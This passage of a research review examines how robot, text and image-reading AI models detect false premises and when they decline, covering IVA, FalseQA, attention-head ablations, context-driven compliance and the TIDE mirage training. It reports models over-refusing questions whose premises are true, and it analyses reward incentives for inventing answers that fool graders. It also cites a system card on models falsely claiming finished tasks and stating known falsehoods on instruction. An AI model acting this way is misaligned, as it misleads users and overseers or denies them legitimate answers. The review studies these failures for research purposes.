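On true instructions, IVA succeeded in 96 of 225 trials and the baseline in 87. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the false-premise training did not significantly harm ordinary performance. The data are consistent with this, but the test is small. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from IVA doing about 5 points worse to 13 points better. The difference varied by task, from a gain of 28 points on sweeping to a loss of 12 on putting money in the safe.

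Both models also did much worse than LLARVA as first published, which averaged 62.2% on these tasks. The gap is largest for taking meat off the grill, where the published model succeeded in 80% of trials, the baseline in 4% and IVA in 16%. One possible reason is that Hsieh and colleagues trained IVA in a single stage, whereas LLARVA was first trained on 8.5 million examples from many robots. In the original *LLARVA* experiments, that first stage raised success on the grill task from 40% to 80%. Comparing two weak models gives only limited evidence that a strong one would keep its skills.

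A more direct measure would be how often IVA objects to a true instruction, but Hsieh and colleagues do not report this rate of false abstention. The success rate gives only an upper limit, because a failed trial could mean either that the robot fumbled the task or that it refused to start. IVA succeeded in 92% of the sliding trials with true instructions, so it refused at most 8% of them. For sweeping, the limit is 12%. On these two tasks, IVA clearly distinguishes true instructions from false ones. The jar results set no limit, since IVA could have objected to every true instruction and still had the same scores.

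Hou and colleagues had to look for signs of refusal in a robot's movements. IVA refuses in words, so counting its refusals on true instructions would have required no new trials.

### An analysis of the wording

Hsieh and colleagues did not report a test of IVA without its camera. But the way they built the instructions shows whether such a model could do well. LLARVA trained on only the first of RLBench's alternative wordings for each task, and the published IVA examples follow the same pattern. *Perceiver-Actor* lists the sentence frames, and *LLARVA* describes what each scene contains:

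| Task | Sentence frame | Can a true instruction become false in another scene of the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | open the [top, middle or bottom] drawer | No, all three drawers are always there |
| Meat off grill | take the [chicken or steak] off the grill | No, both are always there |
| Turn tap | turn [left or right] tap | No, both handles are always there |
| Put money in safe | put the money away in the safe on the [top, middle or bottom] shelf | No, all three shelves are always there |
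| Sweep to dustpan | sweep dirt to the [short or tall] dustpan | No, both are always there |
| Slide block | slide the block to [green or pink] target | No, both are always there |
| Push buttons | push the [colour] button | Yes, the colours vary |
| Close jar | close the [colour] jar | Yes, the colours vary |
| Reach and drag | use the stick to drag the cube onto the [colour] target | Yes, the colours vary |

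Each task's instruction begins with a different verb. "Close" always goes with a jar, and "turn" with a tap. A model could therefore memorise the nine verbs and their objects, and reject any instruction that doesn't match. It would reject "Close the blue safe" because it had memorised "jar" after "close", even though closing a safe is sensible. It could produce the suggestion "Do you mean jar?" in the same way. Only the grill task has two possible objects, so there the model would detect the false premise but have to guess which object to suggest.

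Out-of-domain instructions are even easier to identify as false from a single word, because no true instruction mentions an elephant or a durian. The same is true of some in-domain nouns, such as "mug", which appears in none of the nine true instructions.

From the published description, each instruction's premise seems to be either always true or always false. For example, "close the blue jar" always comes with a blue jar, and "close the blue safe" never comes with a safe. In the earlier formula for the best rule using only the words, every *p*ᵢ is therefore 0 or 1, so the rule scores 100%. A model could do at least as well as IVA's average of 97.8% without seeing any images.

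The test does not make memorisation much harder. The objects are in new positions, but this does not affect whether a safe is present. The sentence frames are the same as in training, and Hsieh and colleagues do not report reserving any nouns for the test. Even a new noun would add only modest difficulty, because a model that has learned to accept only "jar" after "close" can reject any other word, including one that was not in its training data.

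None of this shows that IVA ignores the picture. Its language model and image encoder come from LLaVA, a VLM trained to answer questions about images, so it may well be able to detect whether a safe is in view. It could also use the picture more crudely, by recognising the jar scene and associating it with the word "jar" without checking whether a jar is present. Either method, or ignoring the picture, could produce the same scores here.

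For a robot with only nine tasks, comparing verbs with nouns could even be useful, because it would catch a user who called the jar a safe. But it wouldn't help when a user asks for the red mug, which is usually on the shelf but today is in the dishwasher. The request is worded the same on both days, even though the robot should obey it only when the mug is on the shelf.

### Controls that would settle it

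Four tests would separate the three methods. The table gives the response to expect from a model that uses each method consistently.

| Test | Matches the noun to the verb | Recognises the scene and expects its usual noun | Looks for the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the blue jar" in the drawer scene | Acts | Objects | Objects |
| "Close the blue jar" after someone removes both jars | Acts | Probably acts | Objects |
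| "Close the teal jar" when neither jar is teal | Acts | Acts | Objects |
| "Close the blue safe" after someone adds an open blue safe | Objects | Objects | Acts |

The teal jar test would be the easiest to run. In LLARVA's version of the task, the target jar is always blue or teal, while the other jar can have any of 20 colours. "Close the teal jar" is therefore a familiar true instruction, but it would be false in most scenes with a blue target. The experimenter would only have to swap instructions between scenes and check the simulator's list of colours. The button and dragging tasks allow the same swap. The other six would require editing the scene, for example by taking the steak off the grill.

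One test would be to remove the jars, as *LIBERO-PRO* does with the salad dressing, and check whether IVA replies that the jar is missing. Adding a safe and asking IVA to close it is just as important. A model that objects to every instruction would pass all the tests in which it should object, and only an instruction with a true premise and an unusual noun would reveal the problem. IVA never learned to close a safe, so the experimenter should record whether it accepts the request, not whether it succeeds.

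Another useful test would keep the instruction and blank the picture, as *LA4VLA* does for movement commands. If IVA still asked "Do you mean jar?" when given a black image, its suggestion could not have come from seeing a jar. The first word of IVA's reply determines whether it objects, so a precise test could compare that word's probability with the real picture and with a blank one. A large change would suggest that the picture influences the decision, though it might only mean that blank pictures confuse the model. If the probability stayed the same for every instruction, that would be strong evidence that the decision depends on the instruction alone.

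Training a classifier on the instructions alone would test whether IVA's score can be matched without images. If the classifier reached about 98% on the same test, IVA's detection rate would not be evidence that it uses its camera.

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. RLBench has a narrow range of objects and scenes, with few distracting objects. The instructions are short, and the proportions of false premises are artificial. They have not validated IVA on a real robot, where lighting, sensor noise and ordinary speech could reduce its accuracy. IVA's suggestions are limited to the types of false premise in its training data, and it does not handle long conversations or requests whose meaning depends on context. They warn that a model of this size may be too slow for some robots. They do not discuss whether the model could detect false premises from the wording alone.

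The other accounts of IVA do not answer that question. The preprint that Hsieh and colleagues posted in August 2025 has the same table as the paper published in November, and the project page adds no further tests. Hou and colleagues cite the work in 2026, but IVA is not among the eight models they ran on ConflictVLA-Bench. That benchmark would need an addition to answer the question, because, like IVA's own test, it keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction. Hsieh and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could swap the jar instructions without collecting new demonstrations.

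## What text models learn from false-premise examples

Researchers can take objects off a robot's table or edit a passage in a text model's prompt, but they can't easily remove a single fact from the model's memory. So they instead ask the model about the premise directly, change the words around it, or trace what happens inside the model as it processes the question.

### Training on FalseQA

In 2023, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned OPT, T5 and MACAW models with between 350 million and 11 billion parameters on FalseQA. MACAW is a version of T5 that its developers had already trained to answer questions. In the first experiment, the models only had to label each question's premise as true or false. Half the premises were false, so guessing would score 50%. The smallest OPT model scored 65.1%, the largest T5 model 84.0% and the largest MACAW model 86.6%. Hu and colleagues expect an average person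 to label almost all of them correctly.

Their best-known result is that a few hundred examples produce much of this gain. With 256 pairs (512 questions), each of the three models with at least 2.7 billion parameters scored above 70%. Each doubling of the number of pairs raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount.

In the second experiment, the model first wrote "tricky question" or "true question" and then gave an explanation or an answer. Because the label is only a few tokens long, Hu and colleagues gave it a separate term in the loss so that the longer explanation would not outweigh it. MACAW-11B labelled 79.2% of questions correctly after training on 256 pairs and 87.1% after training on all 1,187. Before training, it had objected to 8.7% of the false-premise questions in a sample that Hu and colleagues read by hand.

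The explanations are harder to judge. Hu and colleagues scored them by their word overlap with human explanations, which rewards repeating the words of the question. In a random sample of ten false-premise questions, MACAW-11B labelled nine correctly. One of the nine was whether a spider's shell helps it breathe. The model labelled this a tricky question, but its explanation, "A spider's shell is not helpful to its breath," still assumes that spiders have shells.

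Training on FalseQA alone also made the models object to ordinary questions. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues mixed in questions from ARC-DA, a general question-answering dataset. With only 80 of these, repeated throughout training, MACAW-11B objected to 1.4% of ordinary questions instead of 12.6%, and its accuracy on FalseQA barely changed, at 86.7%. But ARC-DA's questions differ in style from FalseQA's, so the model may only have learned to tell the two datasets apart.

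Hu and colleagues split the pairs at random, so the training and test questions contain the same eight types of error and come from the same twenty writers. The models were therefore not tested on kinds of false premise they hadn't seen in training. Training on seven types and testing on the eighth would have been more informative.

The hardest false premises for the models were generally positions beyond the end of a list, such as the 50th largest province in China. Logical contradictions, such as "How to sit down while walking?", were among the easiest. A model can detect the contradiction from the sentence alone, but rejecting the question about provinces requires knowing that China has fewer than 50. This suggests that the models relied partly on wording, although the ranking varied between models and list errors make up less than 5% of the dataset.

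### Whether training activates existing knowledge

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge they needed and that fine-tuning activated it. They base this partly on a pilot test in which GPT-3 said that tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, but answered no when asked separately whether tigers lay eggs.

They write that every model answered such direct questions correctly, but their examples include exceptions. MACAW, which they later trained, answered "Yes" when asked whether tigers lay eggs. Three of the five models answered that Edison had developed software. Across the five questions they print, 21 of the models' 25 direct answers contradicted the false premise.

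After training, MACAW also answered the direct question about tigers correctly. It may have had the knowledge all along but not used it, even for a direct question. Or it may have learned to deny whatever sounds odd. Asking whether crocodiles lay eggs would help separate these explanations, since a model that had only learned to deny might answer no.

A test without fine-tuning supports the claim better. Hu and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-3 to call nonsensical questions tricky. It applied the label to nearly everything and scored 53.2%. With two pairs of examples added to the prompt, it scored 75.2%. Two pairs cannot teach a model about tigers, provinces and software, so it must have judged the other questions using something it learned in earlier training, though that could have been only which words usually occur together. Two other large models, OPT-66B and Jurassic-1, scored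 close to chance even with four pairs.

Several findings would count against the activation claim:

- The trained model rejects false premises equally often whether or not it previously answered the direct question correctly.
- It fails on a type of error that the training data left out.
- It rejects surprising premises that are true.

There is a little evidence that models also learn to reject questions with true premises. Even with ordinary questions mixed into its training data, MACAW-11B rejected six ARC-DA questions in all three training runs. For a question about which planet is fourth from the Sun, its explanation was that the fourth planet is the Moon. For a question about why carnivores depend on plants, its response was that they don't. Hu and colleagues consider all six questions reasonable to reject, but the premises of these two are true. They also acknowledge that it is hard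 to establish what knowledge a model has, and that they did not investigate whether missing knowledge caused the remaining errors.

General instruction tuning also makes models object more often. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined FalseQA with two sets of questions about invented things and added answerable questions for comparison. The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters hardly distinguished the two types, refusing 7.4% of the unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the answerable ones. The chat version refused 25.5% and 10.1%, respectively. GPT-4 refused the most unanswerable questions, 65.1%, and 12.1% of the answerable ones. Since two of the three unanswerable sets use invented names, some of the improvement may come from recognising unfamiliar words. The paper also counts refusals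 by keyword, which can miss a plainly worded correction.

### Facts that Llama 2 knew and did not use

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, built false-premise questions from facts that their models could already state correctly. They took facts about films and prizes from Wikidata, asked Llama 2's chat models about each one directly, and kept only those that the model got right. They then changed one detail in each fact and put the result into four question templates. For example, if the model had correctly said that Einstein won his Nobel Prize in 1921, a question might contain the premise that he won it in 1920.

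Yuan and colleagues discarded every fact about films that Llama-2-13b got wrong when asked directly, so its accuracy on the remaining direct questions was 100% by design. It answered 24.3% of the 4,004 false-premise versions correctly, which shows that a model can know a fact and still fail to correct a premise that contradicts it.

The score is low partly because an answer counts as correct only if it contains the true detail. "Einstein did not win the prize in 1920" would be marked wrong because it doesn't give the correct year, 1921. The score is also an average across question templates, and results varied widely with the phrasing. On the same facts about films, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 52.1%, 42.1%, 2.3% and 0.8% on the four templates.

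Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. They added a sentence for the model to complete with the true fact and measured each head's influence in three steps:

1. They ran the model on the original question and recorded the output of every head.
2. They replaced the false detail with a meaningless placeholder, such as "XX" for the year, and recorded the outputs again.
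3. They ran the original question once more, taking one head's output from the second run and holding all the others at their values from the first.

The head's influence is the change in the probability of the true fact:

*E* = *P*(true fact in step 3) − *P*(true fact in step 1).

A large positive *E* means that the head carried information from the false detail that made the true fact less likely. A small number of heads, mostly in the first half of the model, had a much larger influence than the rest. Yuan and colleagues examined two of these closely and found that they attended mainly to neighbouring words and did little to connect the false detail with the subject of the question.

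Disabling the most influential heads raised the models' scores considerably:

| Model and dataset | Unchanged (%) | Heads disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, films | 46.5 | 77.7 |
| Llama-2-7b, prizes | 14.4 | 38.6 |
| Llama-2-13b, films | 24.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama-2-13b, prizes | 4.8 | 24.3 |

In the smaller model, this required disabling only five of the 1,024 attention heads. Disabling randomly chosen heads left its score on films at 46.2%. Disabling heads that Yuan and colleagues had identified using prizes worked about as well on films (76.6% to 77.4%), so the heads are not specific to one subject.

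These results show that the model had the true fact available and that the false detail interfered with it. They don't show that the model can detect a false premise, because Yuan and colleagues disabled the heads only at the words of the false detail, which someone has to identify in advance. Disabling the heads may work like crossing out "1920" in the question, which would make "1921" a more likely answer. The main experiments also don't test whether disabling the same heads at a true detail would harm the answer.

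### Corrections that disappear inside a routine task

The Llama 2 results are from 2024, and newer models correct isolated false premises much more reliably. Between January and March 2026, Chen and colleagues tested eight models on their 300 premises, and seven corrected more than 90% when the premise appeared alone. They then repeated each premise in up to ten contexts. Each context combined background about the user, a format or length for the answer, and a phrase that discouraged extra comments. Another language model, given a description of the error, judged whether each reply corrected it.

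| Model | Corrected alone (%) | Of these, not corrected in at least one context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 81.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7 | 19.3 |

The right-hand column gives the share of premises for which the model presented the false claim as fact, without hedging, in at least one of the ten contexts. This share can be much higher than the rate for a single context. A model that did this 20% of the time, independently in each context, would have a share of 1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰, or about 89%. In a separate comparison, apparently with one combined context per premise, GPT-5.1 went along with 30% of the false premises, Gemini 3 Flash with 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4%. These rates are closer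 to what a user would see in a single request.

In the same comparison, saying who the user was and what the task was for raised the rate of full compliance by only 0.4 percentage points on average across six models. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, and a mild phrase discouraging extra comments raised it by 10.1. All parts of the context together raised it by 32.6 points.

Short answers don't fully explain why models comply with false premises. Gemini 3 Flash complied with 29.3% of them with a 50-word limit and 39.5% with a 3,000-word limit, although 3,000 words leave ample room for a correction. With no limit, the rate was 14.7%.

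Stronger wording had a much larger effect. With a 50-word limit but no phrase discouraging comments, GPT-5.1 complied with 10.3% of the false premises. When the prompt also told it to state the content as fact without caveats, it complied with 90.0%. A more forceful version, which told it to ignore safety guidelines and not to question the premise, reduced the rate to 38.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this last prompt triggered the model's safety training. If so, the wording made the model more likely to correct the error, although the error was no easier to detect.

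When a prompt contains a false premise and says "no disclaimers needed", the models often follow that instruction and leave the error uncorrected. This is reasonable if the user wants fiction or already knows about the error. But a student who asks for a paragraph on GPT-4's release in 2019 probably wants a true paragraph, and doesn't know that asking for no disclaimers will prevent a correction. The student's instruction then conflicts with the student's wish for accuracy.

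Chen and colleagues also argue that the model detects the error internally whether the premise appears alone or in context. They examined 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected alone but not in context. The model's internal representations of the false words were nearly identical in the two conditions, and the words' surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the model rated them, was highly correlated (*r* = 0.96). This is weak evidence, because the same words would probably have similar surprisal in both prompts even if they were true. Comparing false claims with true ones in the same contexts would be more convincing.

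Their attempt to restore the corrections is more persuasive. They took the average difference between the model's internal states with and without the context, and added it back while the model wrote its reply. Qwen3.5-9B then corrected 58.2% of the 134 premises, compared with 20.5% when they only told it to check facts. Adding the difference supplied no new information about the premises, so the model must already have had what it needed to correct them. However, the added difference may have worked by making the model disregard the instructions in the context. It also reduced accuracy on a sample of difficult exam questions from 77.6% to 61.0%.

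### Unsupported facts that complete a calculation

A text model can check a question's premise against a passage in the prompt, but models don't always do this. Madiraju added an invented detail to an arithmetic problem. In one version, the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars. The model replied that it could not work out the total because the problem contained no financial information. In the other version, the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", and the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

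The problem supports neither detail. For questions where the detail concerned a person in the problem, the table shows how often the models said the question was unanswerable and how often they gave an answer, though a reply can do both or neither.

| Model | Called unanswerable, unusable detail (%) | Called unanswerable, usable detail (%) | Answered, unusable detail (%) | Answered, usable detail (%) |
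|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3 | 55.3 | 36.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7 | 74.0 | 18.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7 | 78.7 | 23.3 | 48.7 |

The pattern was the same when the detail concerned someone who was not in the problem. The gap in how often the models called the question unanswerable was smaller in the larger model of each family, and all four models are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

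The Jones example suggests that the models were not checking the detail in either version. The model never pointed out that the problem didn't mention Ohio, and it flagged the missing price only when the question didn't supply one. This supports Madiraju's view that the models check whether they have enough to produce an answer more than whether the source supports that answer.

The models in the main experiment had no instruction to reject details missing from the problem, so a model that used the $3 may only have been working out what the total would be at that price. That cannot explain replies in which a model wrote "The passage states" before a figure that appeared only in the question. The most important next test would include an instruction to reject missing details.

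Madiraju also gave Gemma-4-E2B partly worked solutions in which one intermediate value was either missing or wrong. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the correct answer in 97.9% of cases with the value missing and 34.5% with it wrong. Overall, it pointed out the wrong value only 34% of the time, although it could have checked the value against the problem. This is better evidence that models don't check premises, because the problem contradicts the wrong value, but it comes from one small model.

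That model did worse when it had to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju tried only one such prompt, so a better one might help.

On reading passages from SQuAD, the two Qwen models called the question unanswerable at least 94% of the time, whether it asked for a fact missing from the passage or asserted one. The tendency to accept usable details therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

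### Impossible tasks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts instead of imitating a given reply, and training makes the highest-scoring attempts more likely. If every task has a solution, objecting to a task never earns a reward. Developers can change this by including impossible tasks and rewarding the model for identifying them.

Suppose that a share *u* of the tasks is impossible, and that the model solves a possible task with probability *s*. An invented answer to an impossible task fools the grader with probability *g*. If the model cannot tell which tasks are impossible, the average rewards are:

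- objecting: *u*
- attempting: (1 − *u*)*s* + *ug*

With *u* = 0.1, *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.2, the average reward is 0.10 for always objecting and 0.47 for always attempting, so the model learns to attempt everything. If it can recognise the impossible tasks, it gets 1 for objecting to them and only 0.2 for inventing an answer. Training therefore rewards the model for telling the tasks apart, however it does so. If the impossible tasks share a telltale phrase, recognising the phrase gets the same reward as checking the premise.

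Fine-tuning a model for reasoning can make it worse at abstaining. Chen and colleagues cite this finding from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, regularly tests for related problems. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document for a 2025 model, has a section on false-premise questions. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview adds a test of "input hallucinations". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of that card, these include claiming to have tools that nobody provided and inventing the contents of missing inputs.

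On the false-premise test, Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.7%. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores can't be compared with those in earlier system cards. The LessWrong post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card* notes that the chart's caption calls them a "dishonesty rate", apparently by mistake, since the title and context indicate that they measure honesty. The scores alone don't show how often the models object to true premises.

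Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 again includes tests of false premises and missing context. The cards for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September list no separate false-premise test, which makes progress harder to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers. It is also more willing than other recent Claude models to state something it knows to be false when a developer's instructions call for it and the harm seems low.

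The September card also describes a review of the training data that covered lying and exploiting flaws in the scoring during reinforcement learning. But the cards' overviews of training don't give the share of impossible tasks or false-premise questions, so we can't tell from the test scores how much such examples contributed to the improvement.

### Whether learned abstention carries over to new subjects

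A model that has learned to check premises should be able to check them on subjects its training examples did not cover. Research on a related skill, admitting ignorance, offers some evidence. *R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a method that adapts the training data to what each model knows. According to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), developers first find the questions the model gets wrong, then fine-tune it to answer the questions it knows and to reply "I don't know" or something similar to the others.

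*R-Tuning* applied this to three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The tuned models were much more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered every question. The untuned models were also highly accurate on those questions, which suggests that the tuned models had learned to pick out questions they could already answer correctly. *R-Tuning* also tested the models on tasks outside the training data and concluded that the ability to refuse carried over.

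A model could achieve some of this by recognising difficult subjects. If it gets most questions about medieval law wrong, it can learn to refuse anything on the subject, including the few questions it could answer. A stricter test would compare questions the model can and cannot answer on the same subject, with similar wording.

The 2025 study also uses a variant for models that receive retrieved passages with each question. The training prompts include passages, and the target reply is the correct answer if the model has the necessary knowledge and a refusal if it doesn't. This trains the model to judge what it can answer from memory and the passages together.

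Admitting ignorance is different from correcting a false premise. Suppose a model is asked how many eyes the sun has and answers "one", although it can state that the sun has none when asked directly. R-Tuning would count this as a question the model can't answer and train it to say "I don't know". That would stop the false answer, but the model would be claiming ignorance of a fact it can state, and the user would still think that the sun has eyes. The training data should contain a correction for this question. To test whether learning to correct false premises carries over to other subjects, a developer could train a model on corrections about astronomy and then give it matched pairs about medicine, using only facts that it can state when asked directly.

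## What image-reading models learn from examples they should decline

The picture that accompanies a question is easy to replace, unlike a fact in a text model's memory. Ahmed and colleagues replaced pictures in both training and testing, and taught a VLM to decline when the picture did not contain the answer. They also retrained the model on other sets of examples, keeping the rest of the training the same, to find out which examples led it to decline.

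### What counts as a mirage

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues introduced the term "mirage" in *MIRAGE* (2026) for cases in which the picture is missing or unrelated. They distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model has the right picture but adds something to it, such as a dog that isn't there. If a hospital's software sends the wrong patient's scan, the report may read just as well as one based on the right scan. High benchmark scores don't rule out mirages, because on three benchmarks Asadi and colleagues found that at least one leading model could answer three quarters of the questions correctly without the image.

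If a question is about a street sign but the image shows a wine label, a model that describes the wine label has reported what is there, so its reply is not a mirage. The judge that Asadi and colleagues used, a language model that reads only the reply, tends to count it as one. Ahmed and colleagues mainly used a different judge, GPT-5.5, which also received the question and a short caption of the image shown. It counts a reply as a mirage unless the reply acknowledges the problem or describes the actual image. For the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate is 74% with the reply-only judge and 45% with the caption-reading one. The rates below come from the caption-reading judge unless stated otherwise.

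To validate the judges, two people labelled 420 replies without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. The caption-reading judge caught 96% of the mirages that people identified, but people agreed with only 60% of the mirages it reported. Its agreement with them had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the replies it wrongly counted as mirages were unreadable output, which people labelled separately. The reported rates are therefore probably too high, but the human labels support the main comparison, with mirage rates of 39% for the untrained model and 12% for the fully trained one. The judge's rates were 45% and 14%.

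### Two stages of training

The method, called TIDE, has two stages. The first changes only the projector, the part of a VLM that converts image features into a form the language model can use. For each question, the program takes five candidate images: the right one, a wrong one from the same domain, a wrong one from another domain, and the right images for two other questions. It computes a similarity *s* between the question and each image, and training lowers

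loss = −log [ exp(*s*₀/0.2) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/0.2) ],

where *s*₀ belongs to the right image and the sum covers all five. A model that gives every image the same score has a loss of log 5, or about 1.61. It can reduce this only by making the right image stand out.

This stage follows from the argument that ordinary training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. Ahmed and colleagues prove that when the image is informative, a model that ignores it cannot be the best solution under a related loss, based on the probability of the correct answer. But the proof does not cover the similarity loss they used, and training with the related loss in a preliminary study left mirages near their original level. With either loss, the model learns which image best fits a question, but not what to reply when no image fits.

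The second stage teaches the reply. Each of 3,000 questions appears in four versions:

- with the right image, where the target is the correct answer
- with a black image, where the target is "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank"
- with a wrong image from the same domain, such as another chest radiograph, where the target is that the image does not show what the question asks about
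- with a wrong image from another domain, where the target is the same as for the other wrong image.

The questions come from ten collections, whose images include radiographs, pathology slides, scanned documents and video frames. Training makes only small corrections to the language model's weights and takes about half an hour on one GPU. It uses 3,200 of the 12,000 available examples.

The second stage accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the mirage rate. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 45% before training. The second stage alone reduced it to 6.1%, and the two stages together reduced it to 6.0%. The first stage alone raised it to 73%. The experiments on the choice of training examples therefore use only the second stage.

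### Changing only the examples

Ahmed and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same settings but different examples, then tested each version on 500 other questions. The first four columns of numbers show mirage rates, and the last shows false abstention on questions with the right image.

| Training examples | All unusable images (%) | Black (%) | Wrong, same domain (%) | Wrong, other domain (%) | False abstention (%) |
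|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stock model) | 44.7 | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 96.4 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3 | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| LRV-Instruction | 73.9 | 82.2 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 1.4 |
| All four versions | 6.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

The model in the third row learned to refuse only when the question was faulty. Three quarters of its training examples paired a valid image with a question that no image could answer, such as when it was taken or what its author intended. The target response was the same sentence that the four-version model learned to give for wrong images. Despite all these examples of declining, the model produced more mirages than the stock model.

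Training on the LRV-Instruction data, which GPT-4 wrote from image descriptions, had a similar result. Half of the 12,000 examples in this test were misleading instructions about valid images, and the mirage rate again rose above the stock model's.

The earlier formula for the best rule that uses only the words helps explain the difference. That rule scores 100% on the data with unanswerable questions, because the wording always determines whether to answer. In the four-version data, each question deserves an answer in only one case out of four, so the best such rule is to decline everything, which is right 75% of the time. The image alone isn't enough either, unless it is black, because an image that is wrong for one question is right for another. A model can therefore learn when to decline from the words if they change while the image stays valid, but it has to use the image if the image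 changes while the words stay the same.

Two variations support this reading. When Ahmed and colleagues used one declining sentence for all three unusable images, the mirage rate was 5.5%, so the wording of the reply mattered little. When they replaced the chosen wrong images with random ones, the rate was 5.8%. About 85% of the random images came from another domain, which suggests that most wrong images don't need to resemble the right one. In two further training runs, the random images did worse than the chosen ones by less than two percentage points.

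### The 36 templates

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with unanswerable questions. All of these questions came from 36 templates, so the model could memorise a few odd sentence patterns. The two training sets therefore differ in more than the images. Thousands of varied unanswerable questions might have taught the model something more general.

The results also don't fit a model that relies on wording alone. Most of the model's refusals were in three collections about documents and text in photographs. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the questions there and the templates. The model declined about 60% of the questions in these collections when the image was unusable. But across all ten collections, it declined only two of the 500 questions with the right image. Wording alone would have led it to decline many of the document questions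 with the right image too. The image must have had some influence, perhaps because the stock model already objects to missing documents more often than to missing scans.

The LRV-Instruction result is narrower than the table might suggest. The dataset is meant to teach models to reject misleading questions about valid images, but the test swaps the images and includes no such questions. The result shows that learning to reject a false claim about the right image doesn't teach a model to notice when it has been given the wrong image. It also comes from a single training run.

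### What LRV-Instruction achieved in 2023

The original results for LRV-Instruction were more encouraging. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two early VLMs on it and measured accuracy on positive and negative items:

| Model | Positive items, before → after (%) | Negative items, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 | 53 → 58 | 54 → 68 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62 → 69 | 55 → 78 |

Accuracy rose on both kinds of item, so the models had not simply learned to say no. This was an improvement at the time, since Liu and colleagues describe VLMs that tended to answer "yes" to whatever they were asked. They also found that models had more trouble with wrong attributes and false facts than with missing objects, and that a balanced mix of sound and misleading instructions worked best.

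These figures don't show whether the models checked the picture or recognised claims that are unusual for any picture.

### How closely the model compares image and question

A model can use the image without checking it against the question in detail. It can spot a black image without reading the question, and it needs only a rough sense of the subject to spot an image from another domain, since a question about a tumour can't be about a travel expense report. Swapping in a different image from the same domain is the strictest of the three tests and the closest to a false premise. When the stock model was given such an image and asked which bright white structures form an X, it named the vertebrae. The question assumes that the picture contains such an X, and a model can tell whether it does only by checking the details of the picture.

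Training on some of the versions shows how separate these skills are:

| Right images plus | Mirages, black (%) | Mirages, same domain (%) | Mirages, other domain (%) | False abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Wrong images, same domain | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| Wrong images, other domain | 67.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Both kinds of wrong image | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |

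Training with black images taught the model to recognise only black images. It scored perfectly on those but still answered nine in ten questions paired with the wrong picture, a failure that a developer testing only on black images would miss. Training with wrong pictures from the same domain carried over well to pictures from other domains, but transfer in the other direction was weaker.

Same-domain images remain the hardest after the full TIDE training. On a held-out test of 1,000 questions, averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from other domains, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on same-domain images. Ahmed and colleagues applied the recipe to ten models in 15 runs. The overall rate fell in every run, from a range of 45–88% before training to 3–18% after, and same-domain images had the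 highest remaining rate every time.

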